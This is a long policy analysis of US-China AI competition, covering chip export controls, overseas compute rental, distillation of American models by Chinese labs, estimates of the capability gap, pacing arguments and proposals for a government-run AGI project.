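The American advantage over China of about seven to one in new AI compute doesn't count what Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk attributes a fifth of China's supply to remote access. If all of that is abroad, the ratio of compute in use is nearer six to one, and ending rental completely would bring it back to about seven to one.

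The effect would grow over time. Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash* cites a forecast by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that China would get nearly a third of its advanced compute from overseas rental by the end of 2027 and another 7% from smuggling. The forecast predates the new rule.

Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled chips. Blablová and Rahman estimate that tens of thousands of high-performance Nvidia processors were smuggled in 2024, when Nvidia legally delivered about a million weaker ones. Smuggling added little to the total, but it supplied chips that Chinese developers could not buy openly. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole* reports that some of Nvidia's advanced B300 chips recently turned up in a data centre that China Telecom uses. Huang told the Senate on 3 December that he believed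 computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China, but he denied selling restricted chips to any customer Nvidia believed was diverting them (The Straits Times, *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's grilling by US senators*). Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that Nvidia probably had the controls of a video game chip company (KIOS, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee*, 2026).

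China's own production is growing from a low base. Huawei reportedly made 200,000 Ascend 910Bs in 2024 and aimed for 400,000 Ascend 910 chips in 2025. In mid-2025 its best chip had a third of the 16-bit computing speed of Nvidia's B200. According to figures in Tom's Hardware, Nvidia's Rubin is 17 to 25 times as fast as Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT on very low-precision numbers and has about five times the memory bandwidth. The two speed comparisons use different kinds of arithmetic, so they do not prove that the gap has widened that much.

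Huawei's software is a further handicap. Nvidia's programming system, CUDA, is twelve years older than Huawei's CANN, which developers describe as unstable and poorly documented. Blablová and Rahman found that more than 90% of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 were trained on Western hardware. Many Chinese developers kept their Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's to run finished models.

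Because of the November rule, Nvidia has told its manufacturers to stop shipping servers to the four South-east Asian countries on the list. Moonshot has dropped a $150 million deal to use Nvidia chips in Indonesia and is looking for capacity in Europe, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Moonshot is unusually exposed because it rents its training compute and prefers foreign providers. A person with knowledge of its operations said that losing all overseas access could lengthen the gap between its major releases from six months to a year or more, and that its next flagship, Kimi K4, might slip to around mid-2027.

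Zhipu's GLM-5.5 is also late, but the chip rule can explain little of the delay so far. Zhipu had planned the release for November, and the rule was a week old when Reuters reported the model was behind schedule. One source attributed the delay partly to American companies' defences against distillation, the training of a model on another model's outputs. The same source expected the chip rule to push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later. All of these predictions come from anonymous sources, and a laboratory that is late for other reasons could conveniently blame the American government.

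### Did the controls work?

The best evidence that the controls have hurt is that Chinese companies work to get around them. They rent Nvidia chips abroad, order versions that Nvidia has deliberately weakened and sometimes buy smuggled ones, even though the Chinese government urges them to use domestic hardware. They would have little reason to do so if Huawei could supply enough good chips. Blablová and Rahman concluded in July 2025 that China would stay at least one hardware generation behind unless the controls eroded or China solved several hard technical problems in record time. They expected China to be at a substantial disadvantage for at least the rest of the decade.

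The size of the gap is weaker evidence of the controls' effect. Even without controls, American companies would probably have built more data centres than Chinese ones, and Nvidia had 90% of the Chinese market before the controls began. Measuring that effect requires estimating how many more chips China would have bought in an open market. The 900,000 approvals suggest the number is large.

Huang and other business figures close to Trump argue that the controls defeat their own purpose, because selling American chips to China weakens its incentive to make its own, while cutting it off gives Huawei a protected market (EconoTimes, *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disagrees and says the United States should sell China neither powerful chips nor the equipment to make them. Huang has an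 obvious interest in selling to China, but some evidence supports him. He said in May 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen to 50%, and Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems built around its processors.

But Beijing already wanted its own chips. Its 2017 AI plan listed hardware as a weakness, five years before the first controls, and the state has since put large sums into the chip industry. More Nvidia sales would probably not change that aim. Huang's argument is stronger when applied to Chinese developers, who had little reason to struggle with Huawei's software while they could buy Nvidia's chips. Once they have no choice but to use Huawei's software, their complaints and fixes make it better.

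It is harder to dispute that the controls gave way to lobbying, at least over the H20. But this is hard to reconcile with the claim that strict controls backfire. If loopholes and licences kept American chips flowing to China, then China's progress since 2022 is little evidence of what a strict policy would have done. The rules have also changed too often for anyone to isolate their effect.

Better evidence of whether the controls work may come in 2027. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA (*US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026) that the real benchmark would be the performance of Chinese models trained entirely on domestic chips. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in the same article, called 2027 critical for learning whether Huawei's systems can run reliably through long training runs. If a model trained on one of those systems came close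 to the American frontier, the controls would have become much less effective. A year of failed runs and low output from SMIC would suggest that the controls are still holding China back.

Comparing Chinese laboratories would also help. Triolo says that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on Nvidia chips overseas, while other developers train on a mixture of Nvidia and domestic hardware. If rented compute matters as much as the new rule's drafters believe, Moonshot and Alibaba should fall behind the others. Distillation defences complicate the comparison because they may hurt some laboratories more than others. Monthly delivery figures would help test Huang's theory. If Huang is right, Huawei's sales should rise when the United States blocks Nvidia's sales and fall when it allows them. If Huawei sells every chip it can make in both periods, American policy is not what limits its sales.

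### What the controls asked of other countries

The costs fell unevenly. ASML and Tokyo Electron gave up sales to a large customer, and Samsung lost buyers for its memory. Data centres in Asia now have spare capacity built partly for Chinese tenants. Malaysian operators need a licence for chips that a qualifying American company nearby can import without one, which favours American cloud companies in a market Malaysia hoped to develop. American regulators can harm even a close partner through accident or indifference. Chip designers based in Israel, for example, cannot qualify as "authorized" under the November rule, and Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for those without prior approval.

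The American government can apply its own law to foreign factories, and under the new rule it may respond to tolerance of evasion with import restrictions or blacklisting, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Such American pressure can make other countries comply without agreeing, but it also gives them a reason to look for suppliers that Washington cannot reach.

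China also has chokepoints. After the American rules of December 2024, it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. These minerals are used in products from semiconductors to ammunition. China suspended the ban under a trade truce in 2025. In November 2026 its Commerce Ministry called the new chip rule a breach of the two presidents' understandings and warned of countermeasures, but then extended the suspension. A researcher at the ministry said that China was being patient while the Americans decided what they wanted, and that it had "many options".

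Allies have faced the same uncertainty. The Netherlands and Japan restricted their chip-toolmakers to make it harder for China to produce advanced chips, but in 2025 the United States began selling China better ones. Some governments objected to the Diffusion Rule and others prepared to comply with it, but the United States dropped it within months and the preparation was wasted. The latest rule may not last either. Trump is due to meet Xi again in December, the trade truce expires on 10 January (The Straits Times, *China warns Nvidia’s Jensen Huang comeback doesn’t end ‘malicious’ risks from US*), and Republican senators want Congress to write tighter chip controls into law.

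## How Chinese laboratories stay close behind American ones

American chip controls have left Chinese laboratories with a small fraction of their rivals' compute, yet their best models are only months behind. A common explanation is drafting, in which a follower needs fewer resources because it builds on the leader's work. If drafting explains most of their progress, how fast Chinese laboratories advance depends partly on how fast American ones do, and the United States could perhaps slow down without losing its lead.

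### From DeepSeek R1 to Kimi K3

DeepSeek, a company with reportedly 100 to 150 engineers, released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 was a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI had announced the first such model, o1, only the previous September. In *China's DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race*, amistrongeryet judged R1 at the time to be a little less capable than o1 but ahead of almost everything else on many reasoning tasks.

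The reported cost of DeepSeek's model shocked investors more than its quality did. DeepSeek claimed to have trained it for $6 million, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in one day, according to 80,000 Hours. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes many of the claims about R1's low cost as overstated, but estimates that R1 took about a tenth of the training compute of o1, although its figure for o1 is little more than a guess. *Chinese advances like DeepSeek have ‘narrowed’ AI gap with U.S.* (Lim, 2025) reports that by March 2025 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, thought it "unrealistic" to expect an American lead of more than a year or two.

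Moonshot caused the next big alarm when it released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 (Froman, *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*). This time American officials talked more about copying than about cost. Within a week, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese laboratories that built their models on "theft", and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of building a platform to copy Anthropic's Fable model. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) describes a split in Washington between people who wanted to ban Chinese models and software engineers who had come to rely on them.

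### How far behind they are

Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and that the gap has ranged from four to fourteen months. It compares when the two countries' models reached the same score on its capabilities index. For example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.0 in March 2025, and a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 145.3 on 25 July, four months later.

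The gap looks different when measured in index points. When Qwen3 came out, the best American model, xAI's Grok 4, was about 2 points ahead. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November and DeepSeek-V3.2 in December also scored about 145, but by then Google's Gemini 3 Pro had raised the American best to 154, about 9 points ahead. Each score has a margin of error of several points, so the 2-point gap may not reflect a real difference. As scaling01 points out, progress is visible only when a model launches, and launches are weeks or months apart. The gap therefore widens whenever an American company releases a better model and narrows when a Chinese company does, so an average over several years is more informative than the gap on any one day.

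Most estimates from 2026 put Chinese models three to seven months behind American ones. NDTV reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found that the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched closed American models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites a September estimate by Mozilla of three to six months for open-weight models, and one by Epoch AI of six to seven months between Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5. It adds that the gap could grow to nine months if defences against distillation hold Chinese laboratories back further.

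Percentages can make the gap look very small or very large. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the best American model 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March. Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026) cites that figure as a reason to doubt that China would agree to slow down. On the Artificial Analysis index in November, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 28% lower than Claude Fable 5.2. These percentages depend on how each test awards points, and a government cannot use either one to work out how many months the gap amounts to.

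Epoch AI measures the gap in months between public releases, which leaves out the time laboratories hold finished models internally. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored one point higher on the Artificial Analysis index than Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two months earlier. A forum post, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, uses that comparison to put the gap at under two months, but at about six months once it counts Claude Mythos, which Anthropic already had internally in February. ChinaTalk adds two months to Epoch AI's average of seven, because Anthropic and OpenAI often hold their best models back for months while Chinese laboratories tend to rush theirs out. The extra two months are a personal estimate that outsiders can't easily check without knowing when each laboratory finished training.

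### What a follower gains from the leader

Distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger model's worked answers, is the best documented way that Chinese laboratories build on American work. Developers first teach a language model to predict text, mostly from the internet. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model repeatedly attempts tasks such as maths problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. American firms now use more than half of their compute for reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. Through distillation, a weaker model can pick up some of the same skills without repeating all the failed attempts.

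DeepSeek demonstrated the effect by training a small model on 800,000 examples from its own most powerful one. The small model's score on a popular maths test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. Companies everywhere distil their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is over Chinese companies distilling American models against the owners' wishes.

Distillation has limits. Epoch AI compares R1 with smaller models trained on its outputs. On AIME, a difficult maths competition, R1 scored 79.8%, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. On an easier maths test, the smallest model scored 83.9% and R1 scored 97.3%. A distilled model can therefore score close to the original on one test and far below it on another. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation lets a laboratory reach broadly similar abilities with several times less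 compute, but not ten times less. The laboratory would probably still need to do its own reinforcement learning.

Followers also save effort when they know that something works. After OpenAI released o1, several laboratories built reasoning models within months. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, seven months after its release. Ideas also spread as researchers gossip, change jobs and read one another's papers. American laboratories benefit from this too, and can study Chinese open-weight models in detail, so these spillovers help followers less than one might expect.

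Waiting also makes training data cheaper. Frontier laboratories pay a premium for new datasets and practice tasks for reinforcement learning, which sellers often offer more widely at much lower prices a few months later. ChinaTalk gives the example of two identical laboratories, one of which waits and pays a tenth of the price. The laboratory that waits gets the same training results and can spend the savings on something else. Theft could help Chinese laboratories more than all of this, but it is the hardest to measure because the victim may never notice.

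### How much distillation goes on

According to LawAI, Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for roughly 13 million of them and concentrated on coding tasks that a model carries out largely by itself. In September, Anthropic reported that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages in five months, with Alibaba accounting for more than 151 million.

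These figures come from a company that competes with the firms it accuses and wants Congress to outlaw industrial-scale distillation. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that their progress depends on the practice. Separately, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents, and found that the use of American models' outputs had spread from research into mainstream industry (The Straits Times, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*). Much of that activity produces small, cheap models for uses such as manufacturing. The review shows that distillation is common in China, but not how much it helps the best Chinese models.

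Distillation itself is legal. When American officials complained in July 2026 that some of it might be theft of intellectual property, Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique. Fedasiuk argues that the United States should punish large-scale fraud but not distillation, because any paying customer can turn a model's answers into training data.

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI strengthened their defences against distillation. Both now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect large-scale copying. Anthropic says early evidence suggests the measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%. OpenAI says its own testers used to recover hidden reasoning in 54% of attempts and now succeed in under 1%. Anthropic apparently takes the problem seriously, since the defences may cost it 5% to 7% of its revenue.

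Cutting the data that a Chinese laboratory can collect from an American model by 90% may reduce the benefit by much less than 90%. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens, or word fragments, from Claude, while about 4 billion are enough to distil R1. A 90% cut would leave MiniMax with 10 billion tokens, still more than enough to distil R1, but a 99% cut would leave it with 1 billion, which is too few. There is probably more to learn from newer models than from R1, so the real requirement may be higher. Anthropic expects that "attackers will find ways around these safeguards". ChinaTalk considers programming especially hard to protect because customers need to see the code a model writes and much of what it does along the way.

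### What the compute gap implies

The Institute for Progress (IFP), the think tank that forecast China's use of rented chips, has estimated how much distillation reduces the American lead. According to ChinaTalk, IFP starts with the leading American laboratories having about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese laboratories rent abroad. That advantage alone should put the Americans about 13 months ahead. IFP estimates, partly from DeepSeek's experiments with R1, that distillation cuts this lead by about 6.5 months. The remaining 6.5 months are close to the gap that Epoch AI measures.

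A simple formula reproduces these numbers. Effective compute means physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that runs on it. Suppose that effective compute at the frontier grows by the same factor every year, and that the follower has equally good software but fewer chips. The follower then has as much effective compute as the leader had some time ago, and that time is the lead:

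lead in years = ln(compute ratio) / ln(yearly growth factor of effective compute)

A compute ratio of 16 corresponds to a lead of 13 months if effective compute grows about thirteenfold a year, since ln 16 / ln 13 is about 1.08 years. At that growth rate, a lead half as long corresponds to a compute ratio of 4, because 4 times 4 is 16. If distillation halves the lead, it helps Chinese laboratories as much as having four times as many chips would, which is also how 80,000 Hours describes IFP's result.

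The answer depends heavily on both numbers. This table gives the lead in months that compute alone would produce:

| Yearly growth of effective compute | 7 times the compute | 10 times the compute | 16 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 17 | 20 | 24 |
| 8-fold | 11 | 13 | 16 |
| 13-fold | 9 | 11 | 13 |
| 30-fold | 7 | 8 | 10 |

If the actual gap is seven months, distillation and other drafting would have to account for seventeen months in the top right corner and none in the bottom left. A ratio of 7 is close to some estimates for the two countries as a whole. A higher ratio makes sense for comparing laboratories, since much American compute serves other customers. But 80,000 Hours uses 16 for the whole countries, and a reader who sees 16 in both comparisons could think it is better established than it is.

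The formula may also understate what China gains from American work. It assumes both sides have equally good software, but a laboratory working alone would lack the methods it now learns from others. That is one reason ChinaTalk suspects that all forms of drafting together are worth somewhat more than 6.5 months. Saif Khan, a former White House official, has likewise estimated that the gap could almost double without distillation. His estimate only weakly confirms IFP's, because ChinaTalk's *The Case for DUV Controls* describes his think tank as affiliated with IFP.

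### Could the United States slow down alone?

Pacing means slowing frontier development to gain time for safety work. Its opponents say China would carry on and take the lead. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, said that with an American lead of only six to nine months, "every month counts". ChinaTalk argued in December 2026 that the United States would keep most of its lead under pacing, so it could regulate its own laboratories without waiting for an agreement with China.

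The first of two policies ChinaTalk considers is for the government to limit American laboratories' compute or their use of AI to automate research. Each further step in capability takes several times more compute than the last, so cutting compute shortens the lead by a smaller proportion. By IFP's numbers, halving American compute would reduce its ratio to Chinese compute from 16 to 8 and the compute-based lead from 13 months to just under 10. ChinaTalk concludes that such limits would remove a good part of the lead but probably not all of it.

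Under the second policy, laboratories keep developing at full speed but test each model for longer before release. ChinaTalk does not count this as pacing, because capabilities inside the laboratories would grow as fast as before. But Chinese developers would have to wait longer for new models to distil. If drafting gains them about six months and American laboratories delay release by another six months, the delay would roughly cancel the gain, and the true gap might even widen.

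mtslive, in *America First*, makes a related point. If Chinese laboratories depend on American models for their progress, it doesn't follow that they could take the lead when American public models slow down. Milder measures would cost even less. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* reckons that the concrete safety rules now under discussion would affect the race by perhaps 1% to 2%, and notes that most people who want a complete halt want China to halt too.

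The disagreement is about how fast Chinese laboratories could advance without new American work to follow. Suppose that they are seven months behind and the Americans cut their speed by half. If the Chinese laboratories kept up their present speed, they would gain half a month every month and catch up after fourteen months. If losing fresh American models halved their speed too, they would never catch up. If the Americans stopped completely, the Chinese laboratories would catch up after seven months at their present speed, or fourteen months at half speed.

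Chinese laboratories have considerable ability of their own, and more of the researchers who train in China now stay there. Anthropic, which has done more than any other company to publicise distillation, also lists talent among the reasons Chinese models come close to American ones. DeepSeek has found ways for models to store earlier text in less memory and for reinforcement learning to use fewer computing resources. A shortage of chips gives engineers a reason to look for such savings.

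Epoch AI doubts that this would be enough to overtake the Americans. Testing a new method takes a lot of compute, and some of the best methods work better the more compute a laboratory has. American companies can also pay more. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, against $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. OpenAI developed the first reasoning models, and Google developed the Transformer, the design behind modern language models. But Epoch AI does not rule out a breakthrough by a laboratory with less compute. Its evidence also concerns laboratories that could copy others whenever it was easier, and they might do more original research if they had to.

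Some Chinese developers would prefer not to rely on distilling other companies' models. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, forbade the company's AI division to do so. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a Chinese report that Zhang said distillation could keep closing the gap with the leader but would make it hard to move ahead. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, warned in 2024 that China would "forever be a follower" unless it became more original. Cutting off American models might therefore slow Chinese laboratories for a year or two and make them more independent afterward.

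China might also choose not to race. Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers do not aim to reach AGI and mainly want AI to improve manufacturing, health care, education and government. If that remains true during an American slowdown, Chinese companies might get less state help with an expensive attempt to take the lead. But Epoch AI sees signs in the latest Five-Year Plan that China is becoming more interested in AGI, and an American pause would make the goal easier to reach.

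The risk that model weights will be stolen is the strongest objection to slowing down alone. All the estimates of a lead in months assume that Chinese laboratories have to train their own models, and stolen weights would let them skip that step. Longer testing before release would make theft more tempting, because outsiders could get the most valuable models only by stealing them. A government that wanted to slow development would therefore have to secure the laboratories first.

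The true American lead is longer because American laboratories hold models back, but this is a poor basis for policy if Chinese laboratories can do the same. ChinaTalk's extra two months depend on Chinese laboratories releasing their models quickly, and Alibaba has recently shown signs of keeping more of its models closed. If Chinese developers also began using their best models internally for months, the United States could slow down believing it was nine months ahead and learn much later that it was not.

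### Would automated research make the lead grow?

Chinese laboratories have so far stayed a fairly steady number of months behind American ones, but the same lag may soon mean a larger gap in capability. If the frontier rises by 15 points a year on Epoch AI's index, a laboratory seven months behind is about 9 points behind, roughly the difference between Kimi K2 Thinking and Gemini 3 Pro in late 2025. If automated research tripled the speed of both leader and follower while the lag stayed at seven months, the gap would be about 26 points, as large as the gap between the original GPT-4 of March 2023 and GPT-5.2 of December 2025. If only the leader sped up, the gap would reach about 39 points after one year.

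The leader starts ahead in automating AI research because it has the best AI systems for the work and the most compute to run them. Epoch AI wrote in April 2026 that the gains from automation were perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and that this would probably change within a few years. The gap in capability could then widen even if the gap in compute stayed the same. The timing matters because China may eventually make enough chips of its own. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* forecasts that the crucial period will be 2027 to 2028, when SMIC will still be trying to catch up with TSMC.

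Spillovers would cancel this advantage if copying sped up as much as research did. If both became three times as fast, a seven-month lead would shrink to about ten weeks, and the gap would stay at 9 points. The formula for the lead gives the same result if new software reaches Chinese laboratories almost at once. Hindustan Times compares China to a water-skier behind an American speedboat, who goes faster when the boat does but never overtakes it. AI systems could also help followers figure out how a rival's new method works, and a laboratory that stole a model would gain its research skills.

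But some steps in copying are hard to speed up. Epoch AI points out that a laboratory that understood a rival's new method on the day of release would still need a new training run, which might take three months. At the present rate, the frontier moves about 4 points in that time. At triple the rate it would move 11, more than the whole gap today. A Chinese laboratory with fewer chips could not easily shorten its training runs. The leader could also stop selling access to its best models and use them only for its own research, which would leave rivals nothing new to distil.

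Spillovers therefore seem likely to offset only part of the leader's advantage, unless espionage becomes much more effective. This makes a ban on automated research riskier than other forms of pacing. Limits on compute take away part of an advantage the United States already has, and we can use the formula to estimate the loss roughly. A ban would also give up gains that nobody can yet estimate, and a Chinese laboratory that ignored it could have those gains to itself.

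## A government AGI project against private capital

A few private companies hold the American lead over China in AI. Since 2024, a former OpenAI employee, a congressional commission and a consultancy have each described how the US government could take charge of AGI development, as it did with the atomic bomb. Congress has not created such a project. The companies' spending has grown so much that a government starting now would struggle to outbuild them and would probably have to take over what they already own.

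### From an essay to an official recommendation

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the idea of a government AGI project famous in June 2024. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that the US government will be running some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expects officials to act late but quickly, as they did in March 2020, when Congress responded to Covid within weeks by approving spending worth more than 10% of GDP. A frightening demonstration of AI, or the discovery of Chinese spies in the laboratories, could prompt a similar response. Congress would then pay trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

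Aschenbrenner imagines the government working with the companies through contracts like those Boeing and Lockheed Martin have with the Pentagon, or through a joint venture with the laboratories and the cloud companies. He does not think the state would need to seize the companies. In his account, the laboratories would agree to merge "voluntarily", a word he himself puts in quotation marks.

Five months later, the idea became the first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress*. The commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. It defined AGI as systems that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is closer to what most writers call superintelligence. It asked Congress to let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies.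 It also wanted the Pentagon to give AI supplies a "DX rating", which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before others. All twelve commissioners approved the report, but they offered no specific funding plan, according to Digital Watch's *Congressional panel pushes for AI investment to counter China*.

By then the consultancy Gladstone AI was already working on a year-long study of how such a project could run, published in April 2025 as *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025). The study draws on interviews with more than 100 people, including laboratory researchers, intelligence officers and former special forces operators. Most of the energy and security specialists interviewed doubted that the government could manage frontier research from day to day, so Harris and Harris suggest that the Department of Energy supervise the project while the companies do the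 research. Private investors would pay to improve the AI, and the government would pay for security, oversight and work on keeping it under control.

Their plan also includes offensive operations to delay China's progress. They believe Chinese intelligence has "almost certainly" penetrated all the American laboratories, and argue that the United States has no real lead until it fixes this. Outsiders cannot easily check the claim, because many of the sources are anonymous and long passages of the study are blacked out.

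### What the government has started

The Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order in November 2025, is the closest thing to a national project. The Department of Energy leads it, and officials have compared it to the Manhattan Project. Its purpose is very different from the commission's. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Unveils 26 S&T AI Challenges Under Genesis Mission*, the mission connects government supercomputers, laboratories and scientific data with AI systems, and aims to double the productivity of American research within ten years.

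The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) counts 297 projects in the first year. The department uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the title is less ambitious than it sounds. ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* describes twelve larger awards, averaging about $13 million each. None of the winners is trying to build AGI; they will use AI to model a fusion device, extract rare earths, predict RNA structures and tune particle accelerators.

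About 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, and companies have pledged another $2.5 billion in computing time, access to models and other help, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. Both chambers of Congress rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft would allow about $468 million for Genesis work across three offices. Darío Gil, who directs the mission, says a lack of money limits it. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Gil has also disputed claims that his office is diverting other research funds to Genesis. Under Genesis, the government uses models that companies have built, which gives it no more control over frontier research than other large customers have.

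### Public and private money

Federal agencies spent about $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in fiscal 2025. In January 2025, Stargate, a private data-centre venture led by OpenAI and its partners, announced $100 billion in committed funding. After the first-quarter 2026 results, Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year, roughly 220 times the federal research figure.

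According to *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), a study for Epoch AI, the Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of American GDP in its most expensive year, equivalent to $122 billion in mid-2025. If the economy has since grown to about $32 trillion, that share is now $128 billion. The four companies' planned spending for 2026 would reach that amount in just over nine weeks. The Apollo programme's peak share, about 0.8% of GDP, would now be about a third of their planned spending for the year.

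| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Federal non-defence AI research, fiscal 2025 | $3.3 billion |
| Federal commitments to the Genesis Mission | over $5 billion |
| Manhattan Project's peak year, at the same share of a $32 trillion economy | $128 billion |
| Apollo's peak year, at the same share | $256 billion |
| Capital spending planned by four companies, 2026 | $725 billion |

The comparison exaggerates the companies' advantage. Some of their capital spending has nothing to do with AI, and much of the rest pays for computers that serve customers. The four companies also compete with one another, whereas the Manhattan Project had one goal. But even if only a fifth of their capital spending went towards frontier research, that fifth would exceed $128 billion.

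China's government has more influence over investment, but the sums it has announced are smaller. In January 2025 the state-owned Bank of China published a plan to put 1 trillion yuan into the AI industry. Harris and Harris value this at $275 billion by adjusting for lower Chinese prices, but it is about $137 billion at the market exchange rate. The adjusted figure is a better measure of spending on engineers and buildings, while the market rate is more accurate for imported chips. By either measure, the whole plan is worth less than the four American companies intend to spend in one year.

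### How large a national project could get

Berg and Ho imagine the government starting a project that pools private companies' AI resources and spends a share of GDP similar to that of the Manhattan Project or Apollo. Apollo's peak share of GDP would have been $244 billion a year in mid-2025. Three years of spending at that rate would buy enough chips for a 100-day training run of about 1.2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations. Berg and Ho set aside a fifth of the money for costs other than hardware and assume that the chips run at 40% of their top speed.

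Berg and Ho check this by adding up the AI chips that American buyers already had or were on course to buy from Nvidia. The total equals about 27 million H100s, which could complete 3 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days. Their headline estimate is a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027, about 500 times the largest known in mid-2025 and 10,000 times that of GPT-4. The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. They do not expect power to be the main obstacle, because companies already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027.

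The second calculation includes no extra public money and assumes only that one project can use chips that companies would have bought anyway. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling alone would give the largest project four to five times as much compute and bring progress forward by about a year, compared with about two years for the whole programme with Apollo-scale spending.

Those estimates assumed a start in 2025. A project on the same three-year schedule starting in early 2027 would reach its goal at the end of 2029. If private training runs continued to grow fourfold a year, they would reach roughly the same size by then without any government project. A later project might move faster because it would have better chips and a larger private stock of them to draw on, but most of its advantage would come from controlling the companies' computers.

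### Building, buying and requisitioning

A government that built its own data centres would first need chips. Companies have already ordered much of what the factories can make, so the government would need a legal priority like the one the Manhattan Project had. Using it would take chips away from the companies whose help the government needed. Getting enough electricity can also take years. Past power plants of more than three gigawatts took about five years to build, though Berg and Ho think emergency powers and plants already under construction would shorten the wait.

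Security requirements slow construction further. Harris and Harris doubt that existing data centres can be made safe against Chinese intelligence. Spies can read information from the electronic signals that computers give off, and one defence is to keep the servers well away from the walls, which requires a new building. American data centres also depend on Chinese components that could contain hidden sabotage devices, and moving production of those components to the United States would take years. A government that wanted to build quickly would have to accept some of the vulnerabilities that the project was meant to remove.

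Buying is easier on the people doing the work. The government could sign contracts with the laboratories or pay them to merge, and leave their managers in place. But it would struggle to replace the private money. In 2025, analysts expected the largest data-centre operators to spend $300 billion, which Harris and Harris put at almost 20% of the federal government's discretionary budget. On the same basis, $725 billion would be nearly half. Harris and Harris suggest keeping investors by giving them tax breaks and the profits from any models the project can safely sell.

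Requisitioning computers would be quickest, since they already exist. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) describes how a president might do this under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to accept national defence contracts and lets the president control the distribution of essential materials, services and facilities. If the government took most of the available compute, other companies could no longer train frontier models. This would be close to nationalisation, even though the companies would keep their owners. Companies would probably fight such an order in court, as some have fought the government's narrower threats in 2026.

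The government could requisition data centres, but it could not make researchers stay or work well. Aschenbrenner expects them to face extreme vetting, constant monitoring and limits on their freedom to leave. Many could find well-paid work elsewhere. Harris and Harris say that a large fraction of frontier researchers in American laboratories are Chinese nationals, whom they consider a security risk because the Chinese government can pressure their families. Excluding them would make spying harder, but the project could not easily replace them. If enough researchers left, the government would have too few people who knew how to use its computers.

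### Would investors catch up?

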